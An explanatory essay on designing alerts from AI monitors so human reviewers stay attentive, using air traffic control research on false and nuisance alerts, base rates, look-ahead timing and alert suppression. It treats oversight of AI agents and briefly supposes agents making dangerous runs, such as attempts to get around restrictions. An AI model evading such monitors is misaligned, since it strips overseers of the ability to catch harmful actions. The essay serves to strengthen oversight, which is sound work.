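# Designing alerts from AI monitors so that human reviewers keep responding

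## Alerts, false alarms and what counts as a response

An AI monitor is an automated system that examines another AI system's actions or reasoning and raises an alert when it finds something suspicious. It works on trajectories, each of which is the full record of one AI agent's run, including its instructions, reasoning, actions and results. A human reviewer receives the alert, reads the evidence and decides what to do. AI companies already run such systems on their own agents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes one with several automated layers and a human response at the end.

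Alerts protect nobody if the reviewer stops paying attention to them. A reviewer who has opened forty alerts and found only harmless runs can reasonably expect the next one to be harmless too, and may read it late, quickly, or not at all. Researchers who study how people work with machines call this the cry-wolf effect, in which earlier false alerts make people respond more slowly to true ones, or not respond at all. They disagree about how strong the effect is.

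The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated 11 accidents between 2002 and 2006 in which it concluded that air traffic controllers either had not seen or heard an alert or had not acted on it properly. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) cite those investigations in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* as one reason for studying how controllers respond to alerts. The investigations show that a correct alert can fail because the person receiving it doesn't notice it or doesn't act on it properly. They don't show that useless alerts had led controllers to ignore useful ones, since an alert too quiet for the room would leave the same record.

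Alert designers have proposed several remedies: removing uninformative alerts, accepting false alerts in order to miss few real problems, grading alerts by urgency or likelihood, and having automated reviewers screen alerts before a person sees them. Choosing among these requires some detection theory and arithmetic.

### Hits, misses and the threshold

Psychologists developed signal detection theory to study how people pick out a faint signal, such as a tone of a certain pitch, from surrounding noise. Engineers apply it to alerting systems as well. Each case is either dangerous or not, and the system either raises an alert or stays silent, which gives four possible outcomes:

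- a hit, when the system raises an alert about a real danger;
- a miss, when there is a real danger and no alert;
- a false alarm, or false alert, when there is an alert and no danger;
- a correct rejection, when there is no danger and no alert.

For an alert about two aircraft on converging paths, Allendoerfer and colleagues count a danger as present if the aircraft would lose separation (come closer than the rules allow) *if no one acted*. Without that condition, every conflict that a controller prevented would count as a false alarm.

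Suppose a monitor gives each run a suspicion score. Dangerous runs usually score higher than harmless ones, but the scores overlap because some harmless runs look odd and some dangerous ones look ordinary. The designer picks a threshold, the score at which the monitor raises an alert. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous runs but also produces more false alerts, and raising it does the reverse. Changing the threshold can't improve both error rates at once, because it doesn't change how much the scores overlap.

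Reducing both errors takes a better detector, one whose scores for dangerous and harmless runs lie further apart. Signal detection theory measures this distance, the sensitivity, as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Moving the threshold leaves d′ unchanged. Better evidence raises it.

Where to set the threshold depends on the consequences of each kind of error. In air traffic control, a miss can end in a collision, whereas a false alarm may mean that a controller moves an aircraft unnecessarily. Because false alarms are far less serious than misses, designers set the threshold low and accept many false alarms along with many hits, as Allendoerfer and colleagues explain. A miss by an AI monitor could also be very harmful, which is a reason to set its threshold low too. But weighing each false alarm separately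 leaves out the further harm a low threshold does if false alarms change how people treat the next alert.

### Why most alerts about rare dangers are false

A reviewer cannot see the hit rate or the false-alarm rate. What a reviewer experiences is the share of alerts that turn out to be real, the positive predictive value (PPV). It depends on the hit rate H, the false-alarm rate F and the base rate p, which is how often the dangerous event occurs among all the cases watched:

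PPV = (p × H) ÷ (p × H + (1 − p) × F)

The top line is the share of all cases that are dangerous and trigger an alert. The bottom line adds the share that are harmless and trigger one. The false-alarm rate F is the share of *harmless cases* that trigger an alert. People easily confuse it with the share of *alerts* that are false, which is a very different number.

Suppose a monitor examines 1,000,000 trajectories a day, of which 10 are dangerous, with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of only 0.1%. It flags 9 of the dangerous runs and about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones. Only 9 of the roughly 1,009 alerts are real, so the PPV is about 0.9%. At five minutes per alert, reading them all takes about 84 hours, which is a day's work for ten or eleven people, and each reviewer sees on average less than one real case a day.

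The monitor in this example is 900 times as likely to raise an alert on a dangerous run as on a harmless one. But harmless runs outnumber dangerous ones by about 100,000 to 1, so the monitor raises about 110 false alarms for every correct alert.

For 30% of its alerts to be real, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.002%, roughly one fiftieth of the original rate. With 9 true alerts a day, reviewers could receive only 21 false ones from the 999,990 harmless runs. The table lists some ways of changing the monitor. Its third row assumes that the scores of harmless and dangerous runs follow bell curves of equal width.

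| Monitor | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Misses a day | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.9% |
| Perfect hit rate, same false-alarm rate | 100% | 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 1.0% |
| Original detector, higher threshold | 57% | 0.0013% | 5.7 | 13 | 4.3 | 30% |
| Better detector | 90% | 0.0021% | 9 | 21 | 1 | 30% |

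Catching every dangerous run barely raises the PPV. Raising the threshold can bring the PPV to 30%, but the monitor then misses more than four dangerous runs a day instead of one. Reaching 30% while keeping the hit rate at 90% requires a detector with a d′ of about 5.4 rather than 4.4. The formula doesn't show whether anyone can build such a detector.

Designers also have some control over the base rate, the remaining quantity in the formula, because they decide what counts as dangerous. Allendoerfer and colleagues describe a review of car collision warnings that recommended defining the dangerous event more broadly, as a loss of separation rather than a collision, so that more of the alerts would be valid. Suppose the monitor above were set to detect any attempt to get around a restriction, and 1,000 runs a day contained one. With the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, it would raise 900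 true alerts and 999 false ones a day, a PPV of about 47%. But reviewers would have nearly twice as many alerts to read, and most of the true ones would concern something milder than the events they worry about most.

Alarms in other fields have the same problem. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) argues that because car collisions are so rare, only a small proportion of alarms will point to a real one, even when the system has a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate. In computer security, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large security operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

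A low PPV can also come from a fault in the alerting system rather than from the rarity of real events. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* examines 315 conflict alerts that a West African air traffic system produced over 11 months. Experts classified 313 of them as false, and the causes included a misalignment in how the system combined aircraft position data. Repairing a fault like that reduces false alarms without increasing misses.

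Some real figures for AI monitoring are more encouraging than the worked example. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's monitor had covered tens of millions of coding trajectories in five months. It said about 1,000 conversations had triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from the company's deliberate tests. That is around seven alerts a day, and the false-alarm rate at that severity is at most about 0.01%. The alert count doesn't measure how many dangerous runs triggered no alert.

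### How two air traffic control alerts work

Much of the evidence about alerts and human response comes from two systems in US air traffic control. Conflict Alert (CA) warns a controller that two aircraft are on course to come too close to each other. Minimum Safe Altitude Warning (MSAW) warns that an aircraft is on course to fly too near terrain or an obstacle such as an antenna. The real algorithms are numerous and complicated, with extra logic for noisy radar data and for aircraft in the middle of a manoeuvre, but Allendoerfer and colleagues reduce them to a few steps:

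1. Set the minimum safe distance between two aircraft, or between an aircraft and an obstacle.
2. Set a look-ahead time, at least as long as people need to deal with most critical situations.
3. Project each aircraft's position forward from the present to the end of the look-ahead time.
4. Calculate the distance at each projected position.
5. Raise the alert if any projected distance is equal to or less than the minimum.

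According to *Signal Design Handbook* (Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin, 2025), a guide to alert design sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), CA projects an aircraft's path using surveillance data and dead reckoning, which means extending the aircraft's present course and speed. The projection doesn't account for what the pilot intends to do next. MSAW has a similar limitation, and can go off when an aircraft is descending fast even though the pilot plans to level out at a safe height.

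The look-ahead time has to be long enough for the controller to turn from another task to the right screen, read the altitudes, choose an action and radio the pilots. It also has to allow time for the pilots to acknowledge the instruction and carry it out, and for the aircraft to turn or climb. If it is too short, a correct alert can still come too late to prevent the loss of separation, which Allendoerfer and colleagues call a "hit but late". The four categories of signal detection theory are too coarse for warnings because they count a late hit as a success. A late hit may still help to avert a collision, but the controller had no chance to keep the aircraft properly apart. Sometimes no algorithm could have done better. For example, if two aircraft are landing side by side on closely spaced parallel runways and one suddenly turns 20 degrees towards the other, they lose separation almost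 at once.

A longer look-ahead reduces late alerts but creates premature ones. Suppose two aircraft are flying towards each other, each covering 7.5 nautical miles a minute, and must stay 5 nautical miles apart. With a look-ahead of one minute, the alert comes when they are 20 miles apart. With two minutes, it comes at 35 miles, and the controller has an extra minute to act. But the longer projection is less reliable, because there is more time for a routine turn to make it wrong. If one of the aircraft turns by 20 degrees just after the alert, it will be about 2.6 miles to the side of its old course after one minute and about 5.1 miles after two, which is more than the required separation.

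Allendoerfer and colleagues describe two aircraft approaching the same navigation point from opposite directions, one of which is due to turn 20 degrees in 12 seconds. The conflict alert (CA) goes off, but the aircraft turns as planned and the conflict disappears without the controller acting. They call this "false alert but early", because the alert would not have gone off if the system had waited slightly longer. Waiting longer reduces early false alerts but makes late hits more likely, much as reducing false alarms makes misses more likely. Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, describes the same trade-off for cars, where an earlier warning gives the driver more room to avoid a hazard but is more likely to be unnecessary.

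Better information eases the trade-off, as it does with the threshold. US centres that handle high-altitude traffic also have a tool called the Conflict Probe, which combines surveillance data with route information and more advanced modelling of flight paths. It can notify a controller of a possible conflict up to 20 minutes ahead, but only once its estimate reaches a set level of certainty.

AI monitoring has a version of the look-ahead problem. A monitor can examine a trajectory while the agent is still working, when a reviewer could still intervene but the evidence is partial. It can also wait for the complete record, but by then the agent may have done the damage.

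### False alerts and nuisance alerts

A correct alert can be useless if the person receiving it is already dealing with the problem. Suppose an air traffic controller notices that an aircraft is too low and has begun telling the pilot what to do when the Minimum Safe Altitude Warning (MSAW) goes off. In signal detection theory, this alert is a hit because the danger is real. But the controller learns nothing from it, and it interrupts the instruction that would solve the problem.

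A nuisance alert is one that gives its recipient no useful information. A false alert is one raised when there is no danger. Nuisance alerts include most false alerts, correct alerts about dangers that the recipient is already handling or that are someone else's responsibility, and several other kinds.

Writers define false alarms differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin call an alert a "true false alarm" if it goes off although the situation never crossed the system's threshold, and a nuisance if the situation did cross it but needs no response. Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, separate false alarms, which are random and make no sense to the driver, from unnecessary alarms, which occur when the algorithm classes a situation as hazardous and the driver does not. Air traffic controllers often use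 "false alert" more narrowly, for an alert about a conflict between a real aircraft and one that exists only because of a tracking error. The alert for the aircraft that turned after 12 seconds was a nuisance alert in the controllers' usage but a false alarm in signal detection terms.

The distinction matters for AI monitors because PPV measures only whether the danger was real. Suppose that in the worked example the engineers running the agents had already noticed and stopped 6 of the 9 dangerous runs. The PPV would stay at 0.9%, but only 3 of about 1,009 alerts would reveal a danger that nobody had noticed. A better detector would still flag the other 6 runs, because they were dangerous. To avoid those alerts, the monitor would need data on what people had already done.

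### Compliance and reliance

People respond to an alerting system in two ways, which Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, calls compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting when the system raises an alert, and reliance is taking no action while it is silent. For example, a cockpit light might warn of carburettor ice, which can stop the engine. A pilot who treats the ice when the light comes on is complying, and one who takes no precautions because the light is off is relying on it.

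False alarms lower the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct, so in principle they should reduce only a user's trust in alerts. Misses lower the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of silent cases that really are safe, so they should reduce only trust in silence. A perfectly rational user would make these two judgements separately.

Measuring either one requires knowing what the person would have done without the system. Controllers scan their traffic constantly and often deal with a conflict before any alert, so a count of actions that happen around the time of alerts would credit the alerts with a good deal of work that the controllers did unprompted. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, handle this by treating the person as a second detector with a threshold of their own. The person's threshold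 is

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

and a lower c means a greater readiness to call something dangerous. They measure c in three conditions (no alerting system, alert, and silence from a working system) and then subtract:

- Compliance = c without the system − c when there is an alert
- Reliance = c when the system is silent − c without the system

Without a monitor, a reviewer might mark 50% of dangerous runs and 10% of harmless ones as dangerous, which gives a c of 0.64. If the reviewer marks 80% and 30% when there is an alert, c falls to −0.16, and compliance is the size of that fall, 0.80. If the reviewer marks 30% and 3% when the monitor is silent, c rises to 1.20, and reliance is the size of that rise, 0.56. A score of zero on either measure would mean that the reviewer's threshold had not shifted in that condition.

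Wiczorek and colleagues tested this with 60 students, who had two seconds to decide whether a blurred grid of digits contained a 3. In half of the blocks, a red ("threat") or green ("no threat") cue appeared before the grid. The other blocks had no cues and served as the baseline. Changing the NPV from 75% to 95% had no significant effect on compliance, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that the PPV should not affect reliance, but students relied on the green cue when the PPV was 95% and did not rely on it at all when the PPV was 75%, although green was right 90% of the time in both groups. False alarms had made the system less credible even when it reported no threat. The experiment was small, half of the grids contained the target, and even the lower PPV was about eighty times that of the monitor in the worked example, so the size of the effect probably does not carry over.

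A controller can check the radar while CA is silent, but a reviewer who sees only the trajectories that an AI monitor flags can't check the rest. That reviewer relies on the monitor completely, whatever they think of it.

Compliance also depends on what action an alert calls for. If fewer than one alert in a hundred is real, a reviewer who shut down every flagged agent would almost always be wrong, so the proper response is to investigate each alert. FAA rules likewise require controllers to "evaluate the reason for the alert without delay and take appropriate action" when CA goes off, and the appropriate action may be none. A controller who checks the screen and correctly decides to leave the aircraft alone has complied, but the radio recordings would be the same if the controller had never checked. Similarly, a reviewer who closes an alert after ten seconds may have judged it quickly or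 dismissed it out of habit. Telling the two apart would require giving reviewers cases with known answers, some with the monitor's alert attached and some without.

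## The case for cutting nuisance alerts first

People who favour cutting nuisance alerts first think designers should remove the alerts that give nobody useful information before working on how the remaining ones look and sound. If air traffic controllers have learned that an alert is usually pointless, making it louder or brighter will mostly make it more annoying. The FAA's human factors team, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) have all made this case in air traffic control. Most of the numbers come from the FAA team's 2007 study.

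### Warnings that controllers had and did not use

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2006), a letter to the head of the FAA, covers the 11 accidents that helped prompt the FAA study. Ten were apparent flights into terrain or obstacles, and one was a midair collision. In three of the accidents the letter describes in detail, the alerting software worked as designed but controllers didn't intervene.

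In 2002 a Philippine Airlines Airbus approaching Guam began its descent too early. The approach controller's display showed a low-altitude warning (MSAW) for 75 seconds, and a tone sounded for the first 5. A separate warning in the cockpit led the crew to abandon the landing, but the aircraft hit power lines on a hilltop and missed houses and terrain by about 30 feet. The controller had heard the tone. She told investigators that MSAW alerts "go off all the time" and that she had expected a second tone if the danger continued, but the system didn't produce one.

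In 2004, two pilots died near Julian, California, after taking a descent instruction meant for another aircraft with a similar call sign. A controller at the centre that had just handed over their aircraft received a minimum safe altitude warning (MSAW), decided no call was needed, and removed the aircraft's label from the screen more than a minute later. The two controllers then in charge of the flight said they never noticed their own alert, a 5-second tone with about 15 seconds of flashing letters.

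In 2006 two small aircraft collided near El Cajon, California, killing three people. A conflict alert had been flashing for about 40 seconds. The alarm is audible in the background of one of a controller's radio transmissions, yet all three controllers who received the alert said they had neither seen nor heard it.

When investigators asked controllers what might have made them miss warnings, the controllers repeatedly cited the number of nuisance alarms. This is better evidence than the missed warnings alone, but it comes from people explaining their part in an accident, and there are other possible explanations. For example, the Guam controller had misunderstood how the tone worked, and supervisors said it was often hard to tell where a tone was coming from.

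At least two of the 11 accidents don't fit Allendoerfer and colleagues' description of them as cases where controllers missed or mishandled alerts. In one, software settings kept the audible alarm from sounding in the airport tower until the aircraft was within 5 miles. The tower controller then warned the pilot immediately, but seconds too late. In another, the controller got no alert because MSAW excluded aircraft flying under visual rules unless the pilot asked for it. Cutting nuisance alerts would not have helped in either case.

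The NTSB recommended both redesigning the alerts so that they reliably capture attention and minimising unwarranted MSAWs. It wrote that the redesign would not work unless unwarranted alerts were also minimised. It also described the risk of cutting nuisance alerts crudely. FAA staff had relaxed the MSAW settings to avoid alarms about aircraft that routinely fly low when pilots can see the ground, but the same settings applied to aircraft landing on instruments in cloud. When one of those descended too low at Houston in 2004, the alert came only 11.5 seconds before the aircraft hit a light pole. The controller responded promptly, but there wasn't enough time. The NTSB proposed separate settings for visual and instrument approaches, which could reduce false alarms on visual approaches and give earlier warnings on instrument approaches.

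### What controllers did when alerts went off

The accidents involved only a handful of alerts. Allendoerfer and colleagues studied what controllers do when an ordinary alert goes off, using about a week of computer records from each of 22 facilities. Five were en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports, and 17 were terminal facilities, which handle arrivals and departures. The records contained 36,705 conflict alerts (CAs) and 11,744 minimum safe altitude warnings (MSAWs), even though the en route figures covered only the two busiest hours of each day.

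There were far too many alerts to examine one by one. For each facility, the team picked the sector (a block of airspace with its own controllers) and the hour with the most alerts of each type. They then added one or two sectors with unusual patterns or nearly as many alerts, plus some neighbouring sectors. The sample contained 1,573 CAs and 480 MSAWs.

Analysts listened to the radio and telephone recordings from five minutes before each alert to five minutes after it. They counted any message that addressed the conflict or the low altitude as a response, such as an instruction to turn or climb, a warning to a pilot about nearby traffic, or a call to another controller. They dropped alerts where the aircraft was probably talking to a sector whose recordings they didn't have, because they couldn't tell whether a controller there had responded. This left 607 CAs and 178 MSAWs. Two of the terminal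 facilities contributed no alerts because their audio was missing or faulty.

| | CA, en route | CA, terminal | MSAW, en route | MSAW, terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts with usable recordings | 231 | 376 | 46 | 132 |
| No response from a controller | 62% | 44% | 91% | 61% |
| Ended too soon for a response to have worked | 31% | 36% | 7% | 53% |
| Estimated share that were unnecessary | 87% | 81% | 97% | 87% |

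None of the 1,573 conflict alerts and 480 minimum safe altitude warnings in the wider sample ended in an operational error, the FAA's term for a controller letting an aircraft come closer to another aircraft or an obstacle than the rules allow, so whenever controllers did nothing, the situation resolved without their intervention.

Many of these alerts concerned flights that controllers already knew about. Military aircraft, training flights and helicopters often fly close together or close to the ground by prior arrangement. They made up 52% of the aircraft in en route CAs and 85% of those in en route MSAWs. In other cases, the recordings don't show whether a controller chose not to act or missed the alert, and they leave out anything two controllers said to each other across the room.

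The third row of the table covers only those facilities in the wider sample whose computers recorded durations precisely. A typical exchange between controller and pilot takes about 11 seconds, and an aircraft preparing to land needs another 10 to 12 seconds to level off and start climbing. The team therefore reasoned that a controller's response needs at least 20 seconds to take effect, and that an alert that ended sooner must have ended for some other reason, such as a turn the controller had ordered before the alert went off.

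When controllers did respond, they had usually started before the alert. This was true for 67% of the 394 aircraft that received responses in CAs and 68% of the 56 in MSAWs. Some of these early responses may have been routine instructions that happened to come first, but a traffic advisory, in which the controller tells a pilot about another aircraft nearby, shows that the controller already knows about the conflict. Controllers gave 245 of 357 first advisories before the CA, at a median of 95 seconds ahead of it.

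The remaining responses were often slow. The median time from the CA to the controller's first action was about 88 seconds when that action was an instruction to change course, height or speed, and about 78 seconds when it was an advisory. Allendoerfer and colleagues infer that controllers usually watched to see how a situation developed and did not treat most CAs as urgent. They add that these alerts may still have been useful, since controllers did eventually act.

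The 88-second figure is less reliable than it looks because it rests on 23 instructions, and analysts often couldn't tell whether an instruction was a reaction to the conflict or would have been given anyway. Only three of the first instructions after a CA were clearly about the conflict, for example because the controller used the words "vector for traffic". Their median delay was 4 seconds. Three cases are too few to establish anything, but they are consistent with controllers reacting quickly when an alert gives them new and important information.

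### How many alerts were unnecessary

The estimate that 81–87% of CAs and 87–97% of MSAWs were unnecessary combines two of these findings. Among en route CAs, 62% received no response. If controllers had already responded to 67% of the other 38%, that adds about 25 percentage points, bringing the total to 87%. The same calculation gives the other three figures, within rounding.

This estimate is more reliable for the alerts that got no response. Controllers took no recorded action and no error followed, so those alerts weren't needed to prevent one. They might still have been mildly useful if they prompted a controller to check something and keep watching it.

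The alerts about conflicts that a controller had already addressed are more debatable. Controllers often raise a conflict a second time to make sure the pilot has seen the other aircraft. They did this for 133 of the aircraft, and for 56 of those the first repeat came after the CA, so the alert may have prompted some of these reminders. A controller can also be wrong about having solved a problem. In the Julian accident, the controller had issued a good descent instruction, but the wrong pilot followed it.

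*Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2008), a conference paper on the same work, estimates unnecessary alerts only by the share that received no response: 62% and 44% for CAs, and 91% and 61% for MSAWs. These are the safer figures to use. Both sets probably overstate the national average, because the team deliberately chose places and times with the most alerts.

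Neither set shows that nuisance alerts made anyone ignore a real one, as the researchers acknowledge. They infer desensitisation from other fields, mainly hospitals, where one study found that anaesthetists responded to only 3.4% of operating-room alarms. But attentive people would also respond to few alarms if most alarms needed no response. A later study of five US control centres looked for a cry-wolf effect among controllers and found no evidence of one.

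The 2007 sample couldn't have settled the question because it contained no case in which an alert went off, the controller did nothing and an error followed. The absence of errors also doesn't show that such failures are very rare. If the alerts were independent, zero errors in 1,573 CAs would still be compatible with a true rate of about one in 500. At that rate, the nearly 15,000 CAs that five centres produced in the busiest hours of a single week would include about 30 failures.

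The study provides much stronger evidence that most alerts were uninformative than that this was dangerous. Cutting the uninformative ones could still be worthwhile, because every alert interrupts the controller, who has to look, decide, and then return to the earlier task.

### Seven kinds of nuisance alert

Allendoerfer and colleagues sort nuisance alerts into seven categories:

- **No action necessary.** The aircraft would have stayed far enough apart if everyone had done nothing.
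- **Already addressing it.** The controller is dealing with the danger when the alert goes off. A tone that sounds while the controller is talking to the pilot can delay the instruction or cause a mistake in it.
- **Somebody else's problem.** The alert appears or sounds at a desk whose controller has no part in the situation, and who may still have to silence it.
- **Obnoxious.** The alert is louder, brighter or longer than it needs to be, such as a 10-second tone when the controller looked up within 5.
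- **Using other types of separation.** The controller is keeping the aircraft apart by a method that the software has no record of. For example, one pilot may have agreed to watch the other aircraft and stay clear of it.
- **Repeat.** The alert returns after the controller has acted or decided not to. This often happens in borderline cases, where noise in the radar data pushes the projection back and forth across the threshold.
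- **Surveillance or tracking error.** The software displays an aircraft that doesn't exist, or displays one aircraft as two.

One example of an obnoxious alert is the FAA's Minimum Safe Altitude Warning (MSAW). In the 1990s, accident investigators found that someone at an FAA facility had muted its speaker with paper and masking tape. Whoever did it was presumably willing to risk their job and other people's safety to stop the noise. The FAA then ordered managers to check that speakers were working and unmuted, but this didn't address why someone had wanted to mute one.

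Masking tape blocks true and false alerts equally, and officially switching alerts off can do the same. IFATCA's *Deactivation of Safety Nets* (2024), a working paper for the federation's annual conference, collects examples from its members. One approach control unit switched off its conflict alert because technicians couldn't adjust it to the separation distances used there. A South American provider used the sound of a ringing telephone for every kind of safety alert, and turned it off because it would have rung all day. Elsewhere, supervisors can stop the alerts for an aircraft dropping parachutists, but this removes every type of alert for that aircraft, including those unrelated to the parachutists.

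A better detector would help with only some of the seven categories. More accurate projections would remove many alerts that need no action, and better tracking would remove phantom aircraft. Most of the other categories require data on who is responsible for the aircraft and what they have already done. For an AI monitor, the equivalent data would include a record of which suspicious runs are authorised tests.

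Allendoerfer and colleagues advise against getting such data by asking controllers to enter each instruction into the computer. Controllers would fall behind when traffic was heavy, so the software would have the worst information when the alerts mattered most. The researchers would rather collect the data as a by-product of the work, for example by sending instructions to pilots through a data link that the alerting software can also read.

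### Suppressing an alert without losing it

Controllers in 2007 could already suppress an alert by hand, but they had little reason to. Many alerts ended so quickly that waiting was less work than typing. Suppression was also risky, because the alert might not come back if the situation got worse. A controller who had suppressed an alert before an accident could also expect to be blamed.

The FAA team's main proposal is to make suppression work like a snooze button. The controller silences the alert, but it returns if the situation meets a second, stricter set of criteria. In one example, the alert returns if the aircraft are still in conflict 20 seconds later. In another, the first alert goes off 75 seconds before the projected loss of separation, and a suppressed alert returns when 45 seconds remain. If the stricter criteria are already met when the alert first goes off, the controller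 can't suppress it.

In the 75-second example, the controller gets half a minute of quiet and still has 45 seconds to act, more than double the 20-second minimum. This makes the snooze much safer than an ordinary off switch, because a controller who was wrong to silence the alert gets a second chance, and the snooze does little harm otherwise. The Guam controller believed that a second tone would sound if the danger persisted. This design would have made that nearly true, although she would first have had to suppress the alert deliberately.

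IFATCA endorses reactivation on stricter criteria, and reports that two of its members in the Americas have something similar. Their controllers receive an early notice of a conflict, which they can suppress to confirm that they are dealing with it. If the aircraft are still about to lose separation, a second alert goes off, which nobody can suppress until they are safely apart. This two-stage design is compatible with IFATCA's demands that nuisance alerts be eliminated and that nobody switch off a safety net, its term for the last automated warning before a collision. IFATCA also insists that controllers help decide what counts as a nuisance, which seems right because many of the seven categories depend on what the controller already knows. However, its evidence that nuisance alerts cause harm comes largely from the FAA team's work, so it adds little independent support on that point.

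The second proposal is to suppress alerts automatically in circumstances known to produce useless ones. The software could consider the type of aircraft, whether a flight is military or training, and which runways two aircraft are heading for. It would never suppress an alert for an aircraft transmitting an emergency code. Facilities could find good candidates for automatic suppression by searching their logs for places where controllers keep suppressing alerts by hand.

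Staff sometimes already know what is causing nuisance alerts. In one exchange the researchers transcribed, a pilot asked why flying the published approach set off low-altitude alerts. The controller said the altitudes in the MSAW grid were wrong and added, "I don't know if or when they'll ever fix it." The rules required the controller to keep passing these warnings to pilots.

Automatic suppression can hide alerts that controllers want. Traffic patterns change with the hour and the season, so a facility may need many suppression zones, and a supervisor could activate the wrong one. In 2000, the NTSB recommended that the FAA make its MSAW suppression areas smaller. Allendoerfer and colleagues call this caution reasonable, but argue that where most alerts are nuisances, leaving them on may be the greater risk. Whether it is depends on how strongly nuisance alerts desensitise controllers, which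 their study didn't measure.

The researchers would reduce the danger by having zones delay alerts instead of deleting them. Suppose two aircraft are landing on closely spaced parallel runways. The software would ignore a projected loss of separation 75 seconds away, but raise the alert at 25 seconds whatever the runway. This leaves the controller less time than in the snooze example, and only 5 seconds more than the 20-second minimum, which the researchers say is probably too short. The numbers are illustrative, but a rule for removing nuisance alerts can easily make true alerts late.

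### Repairing faults and changing the timing

Some nuisance alerts can be removed without any such sacrifice, as with the faulty West African system described in *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness*. False alerts made up 99.4% of that system's alerts (the abstract gives 99.9% and the body 99.99%). In 258 of the 313 false alerts, there was no second aircraft. The misaligned position data made the system display one aircraft as two and warn of a conflict between them, or between two phantom aircraft.

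The other 55 false alerts each involved two real aircraft that were far enough apart. The Cranfield University researchers attribute these partly to controllers' habit of closing an aircraft's flight record shortly before it left their airspace, probably to reduce their workload. Without the record, the software could raise an alert about aircraft that were properly separated by height. They recommend synchronising the two data sources and telling controllers to keep the record open.

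The researchers also surveyed 26 controllers. About 73% said the false alerts increased their workload, and 38% said the alerts reduced their awareness of the traffic. When asked how they usually responded, 73% said they analysed the alert before acknowledging it, while 27% said they inhibited the alarms because there were so many. Only seven people gave the second answer, and they were describing their own habits on a questionnaire, but their answers are direct evidence of controllers dismissing alerts without checking them. There were no incidents during the 11 months, and controllers had other, accurate tools that gave them earlier notice of conflicts.

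This result is more surprising because the system produced only about one conflict alert a day, whereas the Los Angeles en route centre in the FAA study averaged 376 an hour at its busiest times. If a quarter of controllers dismiss an alert that goes off once a day, the share of alerts that are false may matter as well as the total number. An AI monitor that sends few alerts could therefore still lose reviewers' attention if nearly all of them are false.

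Alert timing is harder to change without drawbacks. Allendoerfer and colleagues recommend setting the look-ahead time from measurements of how long people take to respond. They had collected suitable recordings but did not calculate response times because the data needed more filtering. They also lacked figures for how long pilots and aircraft take to respond.

The FAA later tested a shorter look-ahead in an eight-week simulation with controllers from several facilities, described in its staff announcement *Getting the Timing Right on CAs*. Terminal radar displays used a look-ahead of 40 seconds, and a preliminary field study in 2018 had suggested that 30 or 35 seconds might reduce nuisance alerts without compromising safety. The participants knew that the experiment concerned conflict alerts but not which setting they were working with, so that their expectations wouldn't affect their reactions.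 The announcement preceded the results, which the FAA planned to publish in the first half of 2024.

A shorter look-ahead is risky until controllers' performance under each setting is known. If a response needs at least 20 seconds, a 40-second look-ahead leaves at most 20 seconds to spare and a 30-second one leaves at most 10, so cutting the warning time by a quarter would halve the slack. The alert is meant for controllers who are busy with something else when it goes off, and they would have the least slack.

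### Why loudness comes last

Allendoerfer and colleagues warn that making an alarm louder before reducing nuisance alerts would irritate controllers and further reduce their trust, though a louder alarm is a natural response to an accident in which nobody heard it. The NTSB's idea of sounding the tone until the controller clicks on the aircraft has a similar problem because it would add a click to every useless alert, although it would have helped establish whether the controllers at Julian and El Cajon had noticed anything.

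The FAA team supports some changes to how alerts are presented. They want speakers close to the displays their alerts refer to, and volume controls that can't go below the level needed to hear the alert over the room. They also suggest grading alerts by urgency. But they rank these changes below reducing the number of nuisance alerts, and that ranking depends on controllers becoming desensitised, which the team inferred from other fields. If controllers missed alerts mainly because a 5-second tone was too short or came from the wrong place, fixing the tone first would make more sense.

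The same issues arose after an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan Washington National Airport on January 29, 2025, killing all 67 people on board. According to Flying's *NTSB Cites Multiple Factors Behind Washington Midair Collision*, which cites the board, the first conflict alert sounded less than 30 seconds before impact, when the aircraft were about 1.6 miles apart. The controller was handling both helicopters and airplanes. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) reports that the controller asked the helicopter crew about 20 seconds before the collision whether they had the airliner in sight. The controller also told them to pass behind it, but they didn't receive that instruction because the transmission was blocked. Neither crew received a formal safety alert, the urgent warning that FAA rules require when aircraft are dangerously close.

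In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, the NTSB's presentation on the controllers' performance, Wilson (2026) told the board that conflict alerts were common at the tower involved and that desensitisation was a concern. Wilson added that the alert looked and sounded the same however severe the conflict was, and argued that clearer signs of severity would help controllers respond faster. The presentation included two proposed recommendations to the FAA about the conflict alert system.

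This is weak evidence of a cry-wolf effect. The controller was talking to the helicopter crew about the airliner within seconds of the alert, and so had not simply ignored it. The controller may have had no indication that this conflict was worse than the many routine ones, and too little time to do much about it. The alert came less than 30 seconds before impact, which left under 10 seconds beyond the minimum needed for a controller to speak, a pilot to understand and an aircraft to move.

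## The case for tolerating false alerts to avoid misses

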